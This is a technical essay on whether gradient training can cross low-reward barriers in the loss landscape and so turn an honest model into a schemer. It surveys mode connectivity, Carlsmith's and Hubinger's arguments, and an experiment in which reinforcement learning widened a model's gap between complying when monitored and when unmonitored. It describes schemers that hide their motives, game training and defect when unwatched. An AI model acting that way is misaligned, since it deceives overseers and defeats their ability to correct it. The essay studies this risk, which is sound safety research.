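# Can neural network training cross low-reward barriers? Flat directions, drift, gradient noise and the formation of scheming

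## What a low-reward barrier is and why it matters for scheming

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it by changing the parameters in many small steps, each of which tends to improve the network's score on the training task. A low-reward barrier is a region of low-scoring parameter settings between two settings that score well. If every small step has to improve the score, a network on one side of the barrier cannot cross it, even if the settings on the other side score higher.

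In AI safety, the question matters mostly because it bears on whether ordinary training could turn an honest model into a schemer. An honest model does well in training because it has roughly the goals its developers intended, while a schemer does well as a means to power for goals of its own. The two may earn the same reward, but whether training could get from one to the other depends in part on how the networks in between perform. A partly formed schemer might well do worse than either, since it would spend effort on strategy without yet getting anything for it.

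### How training changes a network

Write θ for the full list of parameters. In current generative models the list has between a billion and a trillion entries, according to Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. It helps to picture the loss as the height of a landscape, the loss landscape, with good networks in the valleys (the picture has two horizontal dimensions and the real thing has as many as there are parameters, which will turn out to matter a great deal). The gradient ∇L(θ) collects the slopes of this landscape, one for each parameter. Gradient descent takes a step downhill:

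θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets how long the step is. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too long, so the training program estimates it from a small random batch of examples. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The batch size is the number of examples drawn. Gradient noise is the random difference between the batch's gradient and the full gradient, and it shrinks as the batch size grows. Most developers use a refined version of SGD called Adam, which averages over past gradients and adapts the step size for each parameter separately.

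Training steps generally improve the network, but some make it worse. A step that lowers the loss on one batch can raise it on the data as a whole, and a long step can overshoot a valley in the loss.

Developers normally train a language model in stages, each with its own loss. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe three stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous general corpus and acquires most of its abilities. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of example answers, and mostly shapes how the model responds. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of learning from fixed examples, and a scoring process assigns each answer a number, called the reward.

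Real pipelines can have more stages than this. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that some developers add a mid-training stage. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the reward-driven part into tuning to human preferences and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

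Reinforcement learning needs its own way of getting a gradient. The model, here called the policy, assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. The advantage A(x, y) is the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds what the policy earns on that prompt on average. *ExTra* (2026) gives the standard result in one line:

∇ E[R(x, y)] ∝ E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here R is the reward and E is an average over sampled answers. A step along this gradient makes better-than-average answers more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely, while an answer with an advantage near zero changes almost nothing. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), estimates the advantage by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The landscape picture still applies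 with the sign reversed, so a low-reward region is a high-loss region. One limit specific to this stage is that the update uses only answers the model sampled, so a strategy it never tries gets no direct reinforcement, however much reward it would receive.

### Schemers and other models that score well

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines the main terms in this debate. A model is training-gaming when it understands the process that trains it and deliberately tries to do well on some part of that process, such as a rater's verdict or a reward model's score. Carlsmith ties the definition to the episode, which is roughly the span of time that training pressures the model to optimize over. Training does not penalize a model for ignoring what its actions cause after the episode ends.

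Some training-gamers value reward on the episode for its own sake. Carlsmith compares them to an employee who loves getting good performance reviews. Others want reward as a means to something else, like an employee who wants good reviews to get a raise and eventually a nicer house. A schemer is a training-gamer of this second kind that wants reward because it helps the model gain power, for itself or for other AIs, after the episode is over.

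Many models can get high reward without gaming their training. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. The model's goal might become getting gold coins or, if coins were the only gold in its training environments, getting gold things in general. Models with either goal can collect the same coins in training as a schemer or a model that values reward itself.

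Reward-seekers and schemers behave differently later. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A schemer has reason to decline and keep its motives hidden, because it needs influence after training to get what it ultimately wants. This difference is much of the reason Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* rates models that seek good training performance for its own sake as in many ways safer than "classic schemers", while still treating them as a serious risk. In 2023, Carlsmith gave a rough personal estimate of about 25% for the chance of substantial scheming in a goal-directed model that has somewhat more than human ability,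 understands its situation and was trained with standard methods.

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) tested the equal-reward case experimentally. The researchers used synthetic documents and example episodes to give the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 traits including a goal of helping as many people as possible over time and knowledge of how oversight works. They then ran reinforcement learning in three settings where a company rule conflicted with that goal. In one, the model sold subscriptions under orders to push the paid plan on users whom the free plan suited better. The researchers monitored every training episode, so "comply always" and "comply only when watched" earned exactly the same reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model complied 1 to 18 percentage points more often with monitoring than without it, depending on the setting. Afterwards,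 the gap was 43 to 95 points.

The split depended largely on the implanted traits. In two of the three settings, a control model without them showed no such split after the same training. In the third it showed some, which the researchers traced to rule-following rather than reasoning about oversight. The model with the traits already behaved this way occasionally before reinforcement learning began, so the training amplified an existing behavior. Barriers matter for how a network without those dispositions would acquire them. Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* points out that SGD cannot "hop" to a distant network and gets there only if tiny changes along the way raise reward.

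### Measuring a barrier

Take two trained networks, A and B, and any continuous path through parameter space that leads from one to the other. Write γ(t) for the point a fraction t of the way along, so that γ(0) = A and γ(1) = B. The barrier on this path is the largest excess of the loss over a straight-line blend of the losses at the two ends:

barrier(γ) = max over t in [0, 1] of { L(γ(t)) − (1 − t)·L(A) − t·L(B) }

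*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) measured this quantity between pairs of networks along the straight line γ(t) = (1 − t)A + tB. *BUMP* (2026) has a variant that subtracts the plain average of the two end losses, which gives the same value when A and B have equal loss.

A barrier is a property of a particular path between two networks. Even if the straight line between them has a high barrier, a curved path may have none, so the networks are cut off from each other only if every path has a barrier. Nobody can check every path in practice, so researchers search for paths with low barriers. The lowest barrier they find is an upper limit on the lowest one that exists. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, started from the straight line, added ten adjustable sine-shaped bends, and used an optimizer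 to reduce the loss along the whole curve. They then recorded the highest loss that remained. On small networks trained on handwritten digits, solutions found by SGD had lower barriers between them than solutions found by a method that also uses curvature. Barrier height thus depends on which solutions the training method finds, as well as on the task.

The smallest useful example has one parameter, x, and the loss

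L(x) = (x² − 1)²

The loss (x² − 1)² is 0 at x = −1 and x = 1, and 1 at x = 0. Any continuous path along the line from −1 to 1 passes through 0, so the barrier has height 1. The slope is 4x(x² − 1). At x = −0.5 the slope is 1.5, so a gradient step with learning rate 0.05 moves the point to −0.575, back towards −1. With steps this small, a point that starts between −1 and 0 never reaches the other side of the barrier.

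Now add a second parameter:

L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever x² + y² = 1, so the two separate minima are now points on a circle of minima. The straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) still crosses a barrier at the centre, where the loss is 1, but either half of the circle goes around the barrier at zero loss.

Plain gradient descent with small steps won't move a point along that path. The gradient is 4(x² + y² − 1)·(x, y). On the circle the first factor is zero, so the gradient vanishes and the point stays where it is. Off the circle the gradient points straight towards or away from the centre, so the point moves in or out along its own ray and its angle never changes. The circle is a flat direction, which means that moving along it doesn't change the loss, but a network that gradient descent has brought to (−1, 0) stays there.

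Arguments about scheming often conflate whether a flat path exists, whether training moves along it, and where training ends up. The circle shows only that a path exists. Something else has to move the point along it, and where the point ends up depends on what that is. Random kicks along the circle make the point wander, and after long enough it is about equally likely to be anywhere on it. Subtracting 0.001·x from the loss instead adds a slight tilt, and a point nudged slightly off (−1, 0) then slides round to the neighbourhood of (1, 0). The loss at the two ends differs by only 0.002, while the hill has height 1, so a tilt far too weak to push the point over the hill can determine where it ends up once there is a way round.

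Something similar happens in real training. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which can reach the same finished text through many different sequences of intermediate steps. If the reward depends only on the finished text, it is flat across those sequences. Yet a sequence that the model happens to sample slightly more often early on gets more positive updates, which make it even more likely to be sampled. The paper proposes this mechanism but does not prove that training must always collapse in this way. Still, the mechanism shows that training can change a model even where the reward is flat.

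### Barriers and plateaus

A plateau is a region where the loss barely changes in any direction. The gradient gives almost no guidance there, although nothing in the region is penalized. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, describe how the gradient typically stays close to zero for a long time and then suddenly grows. One known cause is that a network gets close to a state where a smaller network could do the same job, for instance because two of its neurons compute the same thing.

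Reinforcement learning can plateau when groups of sampled answers produce no update. In GRPO, this happens when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G for a model that succeeds on a prompt with probability p and samples G answers. The paper mostly uses groups of 16. At that size, about 85% of groups produce no update when the success rate is 1%, compared with about 3 in 100,000 when it is 50%.

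If a half-built schemer reasons about its situation at length and makes more mistakes on the task as a result, it faces a barrier, and SGD works against every step into it. If the half-built machinery sits in the network without affecting any answer, reward neither hinders nor helps the change, so getting across takes time and some source of movement other than reward. An argument that gradients would not build a schemer step by step may refer to either situation, and the remedies differ.

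### Four proposed routes

Training might go around the barrier. The half circle needed only one extra dimension, and real networks have billions. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) found curved paths between trained networks along which the loss stayed very close to its level at the ends. This is called mode connectivity. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) counts two minima as connected along a path if the path has no barrier.

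Gradient noise, or steps too long to follow the slope, might also carry training over the top of the barrier. A long step does this even in the one-parameter example. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step from x = −1.6 lands at about 0.40, on the far side of the hill, and the point then settles at 1.

The circle suggests drift as a route. If many networks earn the same reward, chance and the optimizer's side effects may move training from one to another without it having to cross a low-reward barrier at any stage.

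The last route is a change of objective. A barrier exists only relative to a particular loss, and developers change the loss between training stages. If we train the one-parameter model on (x − 1)² for a while, x moves from −1 to 1 without meeting a barrier, and it stays at 1 when we switch back to the original loss.

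## The view that step-by-step search keeps training away from schemers

On one view, SGD's small steps keep honest models from becoming schemers. If no small change brings any of the benefits of scheming, the gradient never points towards a schemer, however well a finished schemer would score. Carlsmith raises this point as an objection to the "nearest max-reward goal" story, one account of how training might produce schemers.

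### The nearest goal that earns full reward

A max-reward goal, in Carlsmith's sense, is one that earns a model about as much reward in training as its abilities allow. The story runs as follows:

1. By the time a model understands that it is in training, it is pursuing a goal that earns less than the maximum.
2. The model now knows enough to game its training, but its current goal gives it no motive to.
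3. The easiest way for SGD to bring the model to maximum reward is to give it a goal that motivates scheming.
4. SGD therefore turns the model into a schemer.

"Easiest" roughly means the direction in which reward rises most steeply. The main reason to think this direction leads to a schemer is that a wide variety of ambitious long-term goals could motivate scheming, so one of them may well be close to whatever goal the model has. Carlsmith compares this to a town with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the restaurant nearest to a given house is probably Chinese. The odds change if all the Chinese restaurants are in the same distant neighbourhood, and schemer-like goals could be grouped in a similar way. If the model starts with a goal confined to the episode, every schemer-like goal requires it to care about what happens after the episode, so if that change is hard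 for SGD to produce, all of those goals are far away.

The incrementalism objection attacks the story at its third step:

1. SGD cannot hop to a distant network.
2. For SGD to build a schemer because scheming pays, there must be a continuous path from the current model to the schemer on which each tiny change raises reward.
3. Scheming may pay only once its parts are all in place, so a half-made schemer may gain nothing.
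4. If so, SGD will not turn a model into a schemer for the sake of the reward.

Carlsmith gives the analogy of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny adjustment to the strengths of his synapses seems likely to make him care most about the distant future. The argument depends on how much reward a partly formed schemer would get, which is easier to judge in a specific case.

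### From gold coins now to gold coins forever

The standard example comes from a talk by Hubinger (2022), *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. "Deceptive alignment" is an older term for roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming. In the example, a model cares about gold coins in the current episode, and gradient descent changes it to care about gold coins from then on. If the model understands its training, the new goal gives it a reason to do exactly what the developers reward, so that it gets through training unchanged and can collect coins later. Hubinger calls this "a really short and simple modification", because the model already knows how to plan and only the goal it plans for changes.

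A change can be easy to describe even if training can't reach it through small steps. To see what the intermediate stages might look like, suppose the model's original goal is slightly wrong, so that it wants any round gold object and loses reward whenever it wastes time on a gold button. Suppose also that an episode lasts an hour and the model expects its developers to keep modifying it for six months.

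If the goal's time horizon grows little by little, reward stays flat or falls until the horizon passes six months, and only then jumps. A model that cares about only the next two hours, or the next month, gains nothing by playing along, because the benefit would come too late for it to care about. It therefore keeps chasing buttons. It may even do worse than before, since it now puts some effort into gold that it could get after the episode, which earns no reward. Carlsmith doubts, for much the same reason, that slightly lengthening a goal's horizon would produce a schemer.

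The goal could also change in weight instead of length. Say the model values

U = (gold in this episode) + w · (gold afterwards)

where w = 0 is the original goal and w = 1 is Hubinger's end point. Playing along costs the model g objects now, the buttons it has to leave alone, and it expects to gain F objects later. It plays along when wF > g, which is to say when w > g/F. If g is 1 and F is 1,000, the threshold is 0.001, so the plateau covers only a thousandth of the way from one goal to the other. If the temptations also vary in size from one episode to the next, down to almost nothing, each small increase in w changes the model's behavior in a few more episodes. Reward then rises gradually and SGD has a slope to follow.

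The same transition therefore has a long barrier under one description and almost none under the other. How a network represents its goals determines which description is more accurate, and the gold-coin example simply assumes a representation that is easy to edit.

Someone in Hubinger's audience asked whether a related change, in which the model replaces its crude goals with a direct pointer to what its developers want, could happen incrementally. Hubinger answered that it could, because a new circuit would develop alongside the old ones, get better results, and gradually take over. This plausibly explains how a working circuit spreads, but not how the gradient would build a scheming circuit whose early versions add no reward.

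### New reasoning and tangled motives

Hubinger's example treats the model as a planner that stores its goal separately, so that changing the goal redirects everything else at once. Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness and contrasts it with the "messy" kind, in which a model acts on a mix of rules of thumb, impulses and habits of attention. Training will have directed most of these at things within the episode. Getting a messy model to pursue gold coins instead of round gold things takes only a small correction, because its habits are already roughly right, while getting it to pursue power in the distant future would mean redirecting many habits at once.

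A reader's comment on Hubinger's talk gives an example of a habit that has no obvious version without a time limit. A model may have learned to start wrapping up its work so that it can present the result to a human. This habit helps only near the end of a task.

A schemer also needs a chain of reasoning that an honest model can do without. It has to work out that training could change it, that a good score now would help it later, and that it should therefore behave well until it has a real chance to act. No step earns any reward for this purpose without the others. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) lists the difficulty of building features whose parts aren't useful separately among the possible reasons why the path training takes might affect its result. Another possible reason it lists is that features learned early can remove the gradient for later ones. If a model's habits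 already earn nearly all the available reward, replacing them can add little.

Even if the gradient favors some kind of training-gaming, a schemer may not be the nearest kind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no extra instrumental reasoning. A reward-seeker aims at reward directly, so it doesn't have to work out that getting reward would serve a more distant aim.

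Current models offer some indirect support for the view that training misses rewards it could have reached. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many of them probably never learn certain reward hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never try them during reinforcement learning. As a result, they stay closer to the behavior they had after pretraining. This is a judgment about current practice, not a measurement. It also concerns behavior that a model never samples, which is a different obstacle from a barrier between two sets of parameters.

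### Goals that arise for other reasons

The incrementalism objection applies only to long-term goals that SGD creates because they lead to training-gaming. Carlsmith calls these goals training-game-dependent. A model could also develop a long-term goal for some other reason, and that goal could later lead it to game training. Carlsmith calls such goals training-game-independent, and thinks this is the more common story about how schemers arise.

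In the gold-coin setting, the second kind could work like this. Early in training, before the model knows what training is, it learns to want gold coins over all time. In its training environments, that goal gets as much reward as wanting gold coins within the episode, so training doesn't select against it. Later the model learns how its training works and concludes that playing along with training is the best way to get more coins. This doesn't require a path on which each step toward scheming slightly increased reward, because the model arrived at scheming by reasoning from a goal it already had.

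A long-term goal could also form after an AI understands its situation, for instance when it reflects on its various drives and decides what it "really" wants. The behavioral selection model predicts motivations based on whether they lead to behavior that training reinforces. A 2026 follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, names reflection and deliberation as the most important influence that this approach leaves out.

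How likely such goals are is a separate dispute. One reason to expect them is that a goal has no time limit unless something adds one. A model given five minutes to solve a math problem may still care afterward whether anyone solves it. But training penalizes a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward now. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging later generations to solve the problem, it scores badly.

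Developers can deliberately set up such trade-offs by offering fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and penalizing the model for accepting. This works best before the model understands its training. Once it does, a schemer can refuse the offer to protect itself. Carlsmith notes that developers may not know when a model reaches that point, and that pretraining on text may already bring a capable model close to it. Even so, Carlsmith considers the assumption that a model will develop a suitably ambitious long-term goal one of the weaker parts of the usual story.

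The two kinds of goal can also mix. Suppose one long-term drive among many starts to motivate a little scheming. Once that scheming works, SGD can keep increasing its influence, since each increase raises reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) finds a comparable effect in a mathematical toy model, where reward-seeking reasoning dominates after training even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. The toy model does not cover scheming, but it illustrates how little protection locality gives against a disposition that is already present. The Kimi K2.6 experiment is consistent with this, since reinforcement learning amplified a split that the model already showed occasionally.

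Carlsmith does not rely on the objection even for goals of the first kind. He warns that people have poor intuitions about what small improvements can reach, as the old claim that eyes could not evolve suggests. He adds that a space with enough dimensions may contain a way through that nobody anticipated.

### Whether the order of development matters

In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, Xu (2020) argues that even a partly formed schemer gains something. On this account, a model that becomes slightly more deceptive will have a slightly lower loss, because learning a little more about its training makes it a little better at playing along. Xu also sees an exception. An image classifier trained on unbalanced labels might conclude that the answer "cat" earns a reward of 0.9, and acting on such a crude theory could score worse than pursuing its original goal.

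Xu's own numerical example does not support the claim of steady gains. In it, a model's knowledge of its environment and its power both grow over time, and deception starts at step 125, once both have passed set thresholds. Deception contributes nothing below the thresholds, but the model crosses them anyway because knowledge and power are useful for the task itself. A language model, for instance, has to learn about SGD to predict text about SGD. Xu also assumes that the model already has a goal that reaches past the episode, or soon will, so Carlsmith reads the argument as a story about goals that arise independently of training-gaming. The argument therefore avoids the incrementalism objection and leaves it mostly unanswered.

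Another argument on the protective side starts from the fact that scheming needs several properties together, including a long-term goal and an understanding of training. The gradient considers each parameter separately, and neither property pays without the other. To put this in the simplest possible form, let h be how far the goal reaches past the episode and s how well the model understands its training, and suppose that reward changes by

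R(h, s) = b·h·s − c·h

Here b measures the benefit of gaming and c the effort wasted on distant outcomes, with b larger than c. The slopes are

∂R/∂h = b·s − c  and  ∂R/∂s = b·h

At h = s = 0 they are −c and 0. The gradient pushes the model away from a longer goal and gives it no reason to learn about training. But if s rises for another reason, as Xu expects, the first slope turns positive as soon as s exceeds c/b. With b = 10 and c = 1, that happens at s = 0.1. The model can learn about its training at no cost, and from there each extension of its goal pays. (The formula is generous to scheming, since it lets every small extension pay. With a six-month threshold there would still be a plateau.)

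Much then depends on what goal the model has by the time it understands its training. On the optimistic view, pretraining teaches a model what following instructions and behaving ethically mean before it has any strong goals, so fine-tuning only has to point it at concepts it already has. By the time it could scheme, it would want what its developers want and have no separate goal to protect. Hubinger thinks the model will probably understand its training while its goal is still imperfect, because improving a goal brings diminishing returns, so SGD will improve the goal and the model's knowledge of the world side by side. In Xu's version of the argument, once a model's goal agrees with the intended one in 99% of cases, the benefit of a further small correction is 99% smaller. The path to a fully honest model can therefore also be nearly flat.

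Hubinger considers training with high and low path dependence. If path dependence is high, runs can end in very different models depending on what they learn first, so it matters how long each route is and how much each step increases reward. If path dependence is low, training reaches much the same simple solution by any route, and an obstacle on one route hardly affects the outcome. The view that step-by-step search keeps training away from schemers therefore requires fairly high path dependence. In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and concluded that training favors deceptive alignment in both cases.

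High path dependence would not favor honesty in particular, because if a model became a schemer early in training, the same locality would make the scheming hard to remove. Hubinger expects that further training against deception would mostly make such a model more careful about when to defect, since that is a much smaller change than replacing its motives.

Step-by-step search keeps an honest model from becoming a schemer only if a barrier or plateau blocks every available direction that leads to one. Showing that one route fails, such as the slow lengthening of a goal, does little to rule out the others in a network with billions of parameters. The view also requires that nothing else carry the network across, whether gradient noise, a change of objective, or the side effects of learning something useful.

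## The view that a path around the barrier almost always exists

Carlsmith raises the possibility, without analyzing it in depth, that a space with enough dimensions always gives SGD some way to reach the kind of model it favors. If so, the incrementalism objection fails. With enough training, path dependence would be low, and only a comparison of the finished models would matter. SGD might favor schemers because they can have simpler goals, or disfavor them because they spend effort on extra reasoning. This argument requires that a path without a barrier exists and that training finds it in the time available. The evidence that such paths exist is much better than the evidence that training finds them.

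### Why many dimensions help

Plain gradient descent stops at a critical point, where the slope is zero in every direction. At a local minimum, the loss curves upward in every direction, so any small move raises it. At an ordinary saddle point, the loss curves downward in at least one direction, as it does on a mountain pass, and the network can leave in that direction.

If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a quarter of critical points would be local minima with two parameters. With 20 parameters, about one in a million would be, and with a billion, practically none. Adding parameters also makes a path around a barrier more likely, for a similar reason. A ridge that separates two valleys has to stay high along every other dimension, and in the circle example one extra dimension was enough to provide a way around.

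Counting dimensions gives a reason to look for a path around a barrier, but it doesn't show that one exists, because real curvatures don't behave like independent coin flips. Dauphin and colleagues made a well-known dimension-counting argument in 2014, which *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* lists among results that rest on strong assumptions, in this case that the curvatures at critical points are random. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that in most cases neural networks have local minima that are worse than the best solution.

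### Curves between trained networks

In early 2018, two groups independently found such detours. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starting points. They held both networks, A and B, fixed and drew a curve between them with one adjustable bend:

γ(t) = (1 − t)²·A + 2t(1 − t)·M + t²·B

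Here M is a full list of parameters. At each step, the search picks a random point on the curve, computes the network's loss at that point, and moves M slightly to reduce that loss. The table gives the worst test results that Garipov and colleagues found along the straight line and along the curve.

| Network and measure | Worse endpoint | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, image error | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% |
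| ResNet-158, image error | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, image error | 4.6% | 67% | 4.8% |
| Recurrent network, perplexity | 79 | 616 | 84 |

The image networks sorted photographs into ten classes, so an error of 90% is no better than guessing. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the next word, and lower is better. The recurrent network's curve has a slight bump. This network is a small language model by current standards.

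The networks along a curve compute different functions. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network partway along the curve. When the second network was at least 40% of the way along, the average did as well as averaging the two separately trained endpoints, which requires the two networks to make different mistakes.

*Essentially No Barriers* used a method from chemistry that places a chain of networks between two trained networks. It moves each network in the chain toward lower loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that none can slide along it toward either end. It also keeps the networks spread out and adds new ones wherever the loss still rises between neighbors. For one image network, the average training loss was 0.0008 at the ends and 0.0046 at the highest point of the path, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network.

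Whether this counts as "no barrier" depends on what the rise in loss is compared with. On a harder task with 100 classes, the loss of another network rose from 0.043 at the ends of the path to 0.298, about seven times as high but still far below the 4.6 of an untrained network. A gradient step depends on the local slope, so even a low barrier tends to push a network back.

Larger networks seem to have lower barriers. *Essentially No Barriers* found this for deeper and wider networks, and Garipov and colleagues found that adding neurons brought the highest loss on the connecting curve closer to the loss at its endpoints. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different method, which infers barrier height from how long two randomly driven copies of a process take to meet. *Loss Surface Simplexes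 for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) found multi-dimensional regions of low loss, not just curves, that connect many separately trained networks.

These experiments are limited as evidence about scheming. The curve and chain searches both start with the trained networks at both ends of the path, while SGD has only its current network and the local gradient. Ordinary training also produced both endpoints. If ordinary training never produces a schemer, none of the endpoints is a schemer, and the experiments don't directly show whether a path leads to one.

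Training can still move through these regions even if nothing steers it towards a particular point. Garipov and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate of a single trained network. The network moved to new parameter settings that made usefully different predictions, and the loss stayed low on the straight lines between successive settings. This shows that SGD can move a fair distance among good networks, but not that it moves towards any particular kind.

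### Why the paths exist

Symmetry is part of the explanation. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections, leaves a network's behavior unchanged but moves it to a different point in parameter space. *Essentially No Barriers* gives the example of a network with two hidden neurons that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Any path from this network to its swapped version passes through networks that make errors. Adding a third neuron removes the barrier by allowing the swap to happen without changing the output. The third neuron takes over neuron 2's function, neuron 2 changes into a copy of neuron 1, neuron 1 takes over neuron 2's original function, and the third neuron switches off.

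Linear mode connectivity is a stricter kind of connectivity, which requires that the straight line between two networks have no barrier. A large layer has an enormous number of equivalent orderings, so two networks might fail this test simply because their neurons are in different orders. Researchers therefore often reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before they draw the line. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* attributes to Entezari and colleagues the hypothesis that, after the right reordering, a straight low-loss line joins any two networks that SGD finds.

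Kuditipudi and colleagues explain connections between networks that are not reorderings of each other. They call a network dropout-stable if it still works almost as well after someone removes a suitable half of the neurons in each layer and rescales the rest. They prove that the loss on some path between any two dropout-stable networks exceeds the worse endpoint by no more than removing those neurons costs. With a single hidden layer, the path from A to B runs roughly as follows:

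1. Reduce the outgoing connections of half of A's neurons to zero and strengthen the others to compensate.
2. The silent neurons no longer affect the output, so overwrite their incoming connections with those of the half of B that can work alone.
3. Shift the outgoing connections gradually from A's neurons to B's.
4. A's old neurons are now silent, so use the free space to put B's neurons in their proper places and restore the rest of B.

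The third step works because the theorem assumes a convex loss, so a blend of two outputs never has a higher loss than the worse of the two. The usual losses for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are convex in the model's outputs.

Expected reward can fall sharply when the outputs of two good models are averaged. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the first two earn a reward of 1 while the third earns nothing. Model A gives them scores of 20, 0 and 15, and model B gives them 0, 20 and 15. A language model picks each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so each model picks its highest-scoring answer, and earns the reward, more than 99% of the time. Halfway between the two models, the scores are 10, 10 and 15, and the third answer is picked almost 99% of the time. Lowering the third score to 0 in both models before averaging avoids this barrier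 and keeps the reward near 1 throughout. However, the guarantee that such a path exists does not carry over directly from supervised learning to reinforcement learning.

Extra width doesn't guarantee connections between all good solutions either. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that for a two-layer network of any width there is a dataset on which some perfect solutions are not connected, even though a network with two hidden neurons could fit the data. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* states that any two solutions are connected if the network is large enough for its dataset. The two results are compatible, because a network that is wide enough for one dataset may be too narrow for another. The proofs that cover every solution typically need more neurons than training examples, and language models train on enormous amounts of text. For networks of realistic size, the case for connectivity therefore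 rests mainly on properties such as dropout stability and on the experiments.

### Networks that rely on different cues

A schemer and an honest model would get similar scores for different reasons, so the most relevant connections are those between networks that work differently. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* tested such networks. The researchers added a small box to photographs, and its position gave away the correct label. Networks trained on these images classified them mainly by the box's position, while networks trained on plain photographs used the objects in the picture even when a box was present.

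To check which cue a network used, the researchers moved the boxes to random positions or swapped the pictures underneath them. They then looked for paths between the two kinds of network. Loss stayed low along curved paths with one bend but not along straight lines, even after the researchers matched the order of the two networks' neurons. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two networks after this matching, the networks must rely on different mechanisms. Other researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuned language models, which can end up in separate basins and generalize differently.

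This supports the view that a path exists even between networks that reach their answers in different ways. A further experiment gives much less support to the idea that training takes such a path. Networks that had learned to use the box were fine-tuned on 2,500 photographs without boxes. One of them had originally been trained on images of which 60% carried a box. After fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, it classified 76% of plain photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 24% when boxes were added in random positions, and when a correctly placed box was paired with the wrong picture, it still gave the label that the box indicated 83% of the time. The network had learned to recognize objects, but it still usually followed the box when there was one.

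The fine-tuning images contained no boxes, so the loss neither rewarded nor penalized reliance on them. To remove this reliance, the researchers added two terms to the loss. One raised the loss on the straight line between the new network and the old one, which pushed the network away from its old solution. The other made the network represent images with and without boxes in similar ways. Accuracy with randomly placed boxes rose to 73%, and the rate at which the network followed a box on the wrong picture fell to 9%, about what guessing would give. A large learning rate could also change the mechanism, but it risked damaging what the network had learned before.

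Like the box-reading network, a model that behaves differently when unmonitored is under no direct pressure to change if training never exposes the difference. The two are otherwise unalike, because reading a box is a very simple skill that the researchers planted on purpose, while scheming would take several steps of reasoning.

### No bad minima, but a problem that is still hard

A path on which the loss never rises can exist and still be of no practical use to gradient descent. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show this most clearly in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, which studies simplified models called tree tensor networks. Each node in the tree combines the outputs of the nodes below it using a map that is linear in each input separately, as xy is linear in x and in y. These networks are simple enough to analyze exactly, yet they can compute any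 logical formula that uses each variable once, and so include problems that gradient descent cannot solve efficiently.

Their main theorem is that every local minimum is a perfect solution under four conditions:

- The network is able to represent the target function exactly.
- The loss is the squared error over all possible inputs.
- The connections form a tree, without loops.
- The parameters at the minimum are the smallest, measured by the sum of their squares, that compute the same function.

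The proof assistant Lean has checked this theorem. The last condition rules out hidden structure that has no effect on the output. This condition is less artificial than it looks, because gradient descent with very small steps preserves it, and weight decay, a common training setting that pulls every parameter towards zero, drives the network towards it.

If the parameters do not meet this condition, bad local minima can exist, and Furman and colleagues construct one. Even then, every imperfect network has a continuous path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. The loss stays constant until the path reaches the smallest parameters that compute the same function, which can be far from the starting point, and then it falls. This is possible even from a local minimum, because the parameters can still change there without changing the loss.

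By this measure the landscape has no barriers that can trap a network, but some targets are still hard to learn. A standard example is parity, where the network must compute whether an odd number of its n inputs are on. Parity is hard because knowing all the inputs but one reveals nothing about the answer. A classic theorem implies that gradient descent cannot learn the general version, where the answer depends on an unknown subset of the inputs, in a number of steps polynomial in n. Related results extend this to SGD within limits on batch size and gradient precision.

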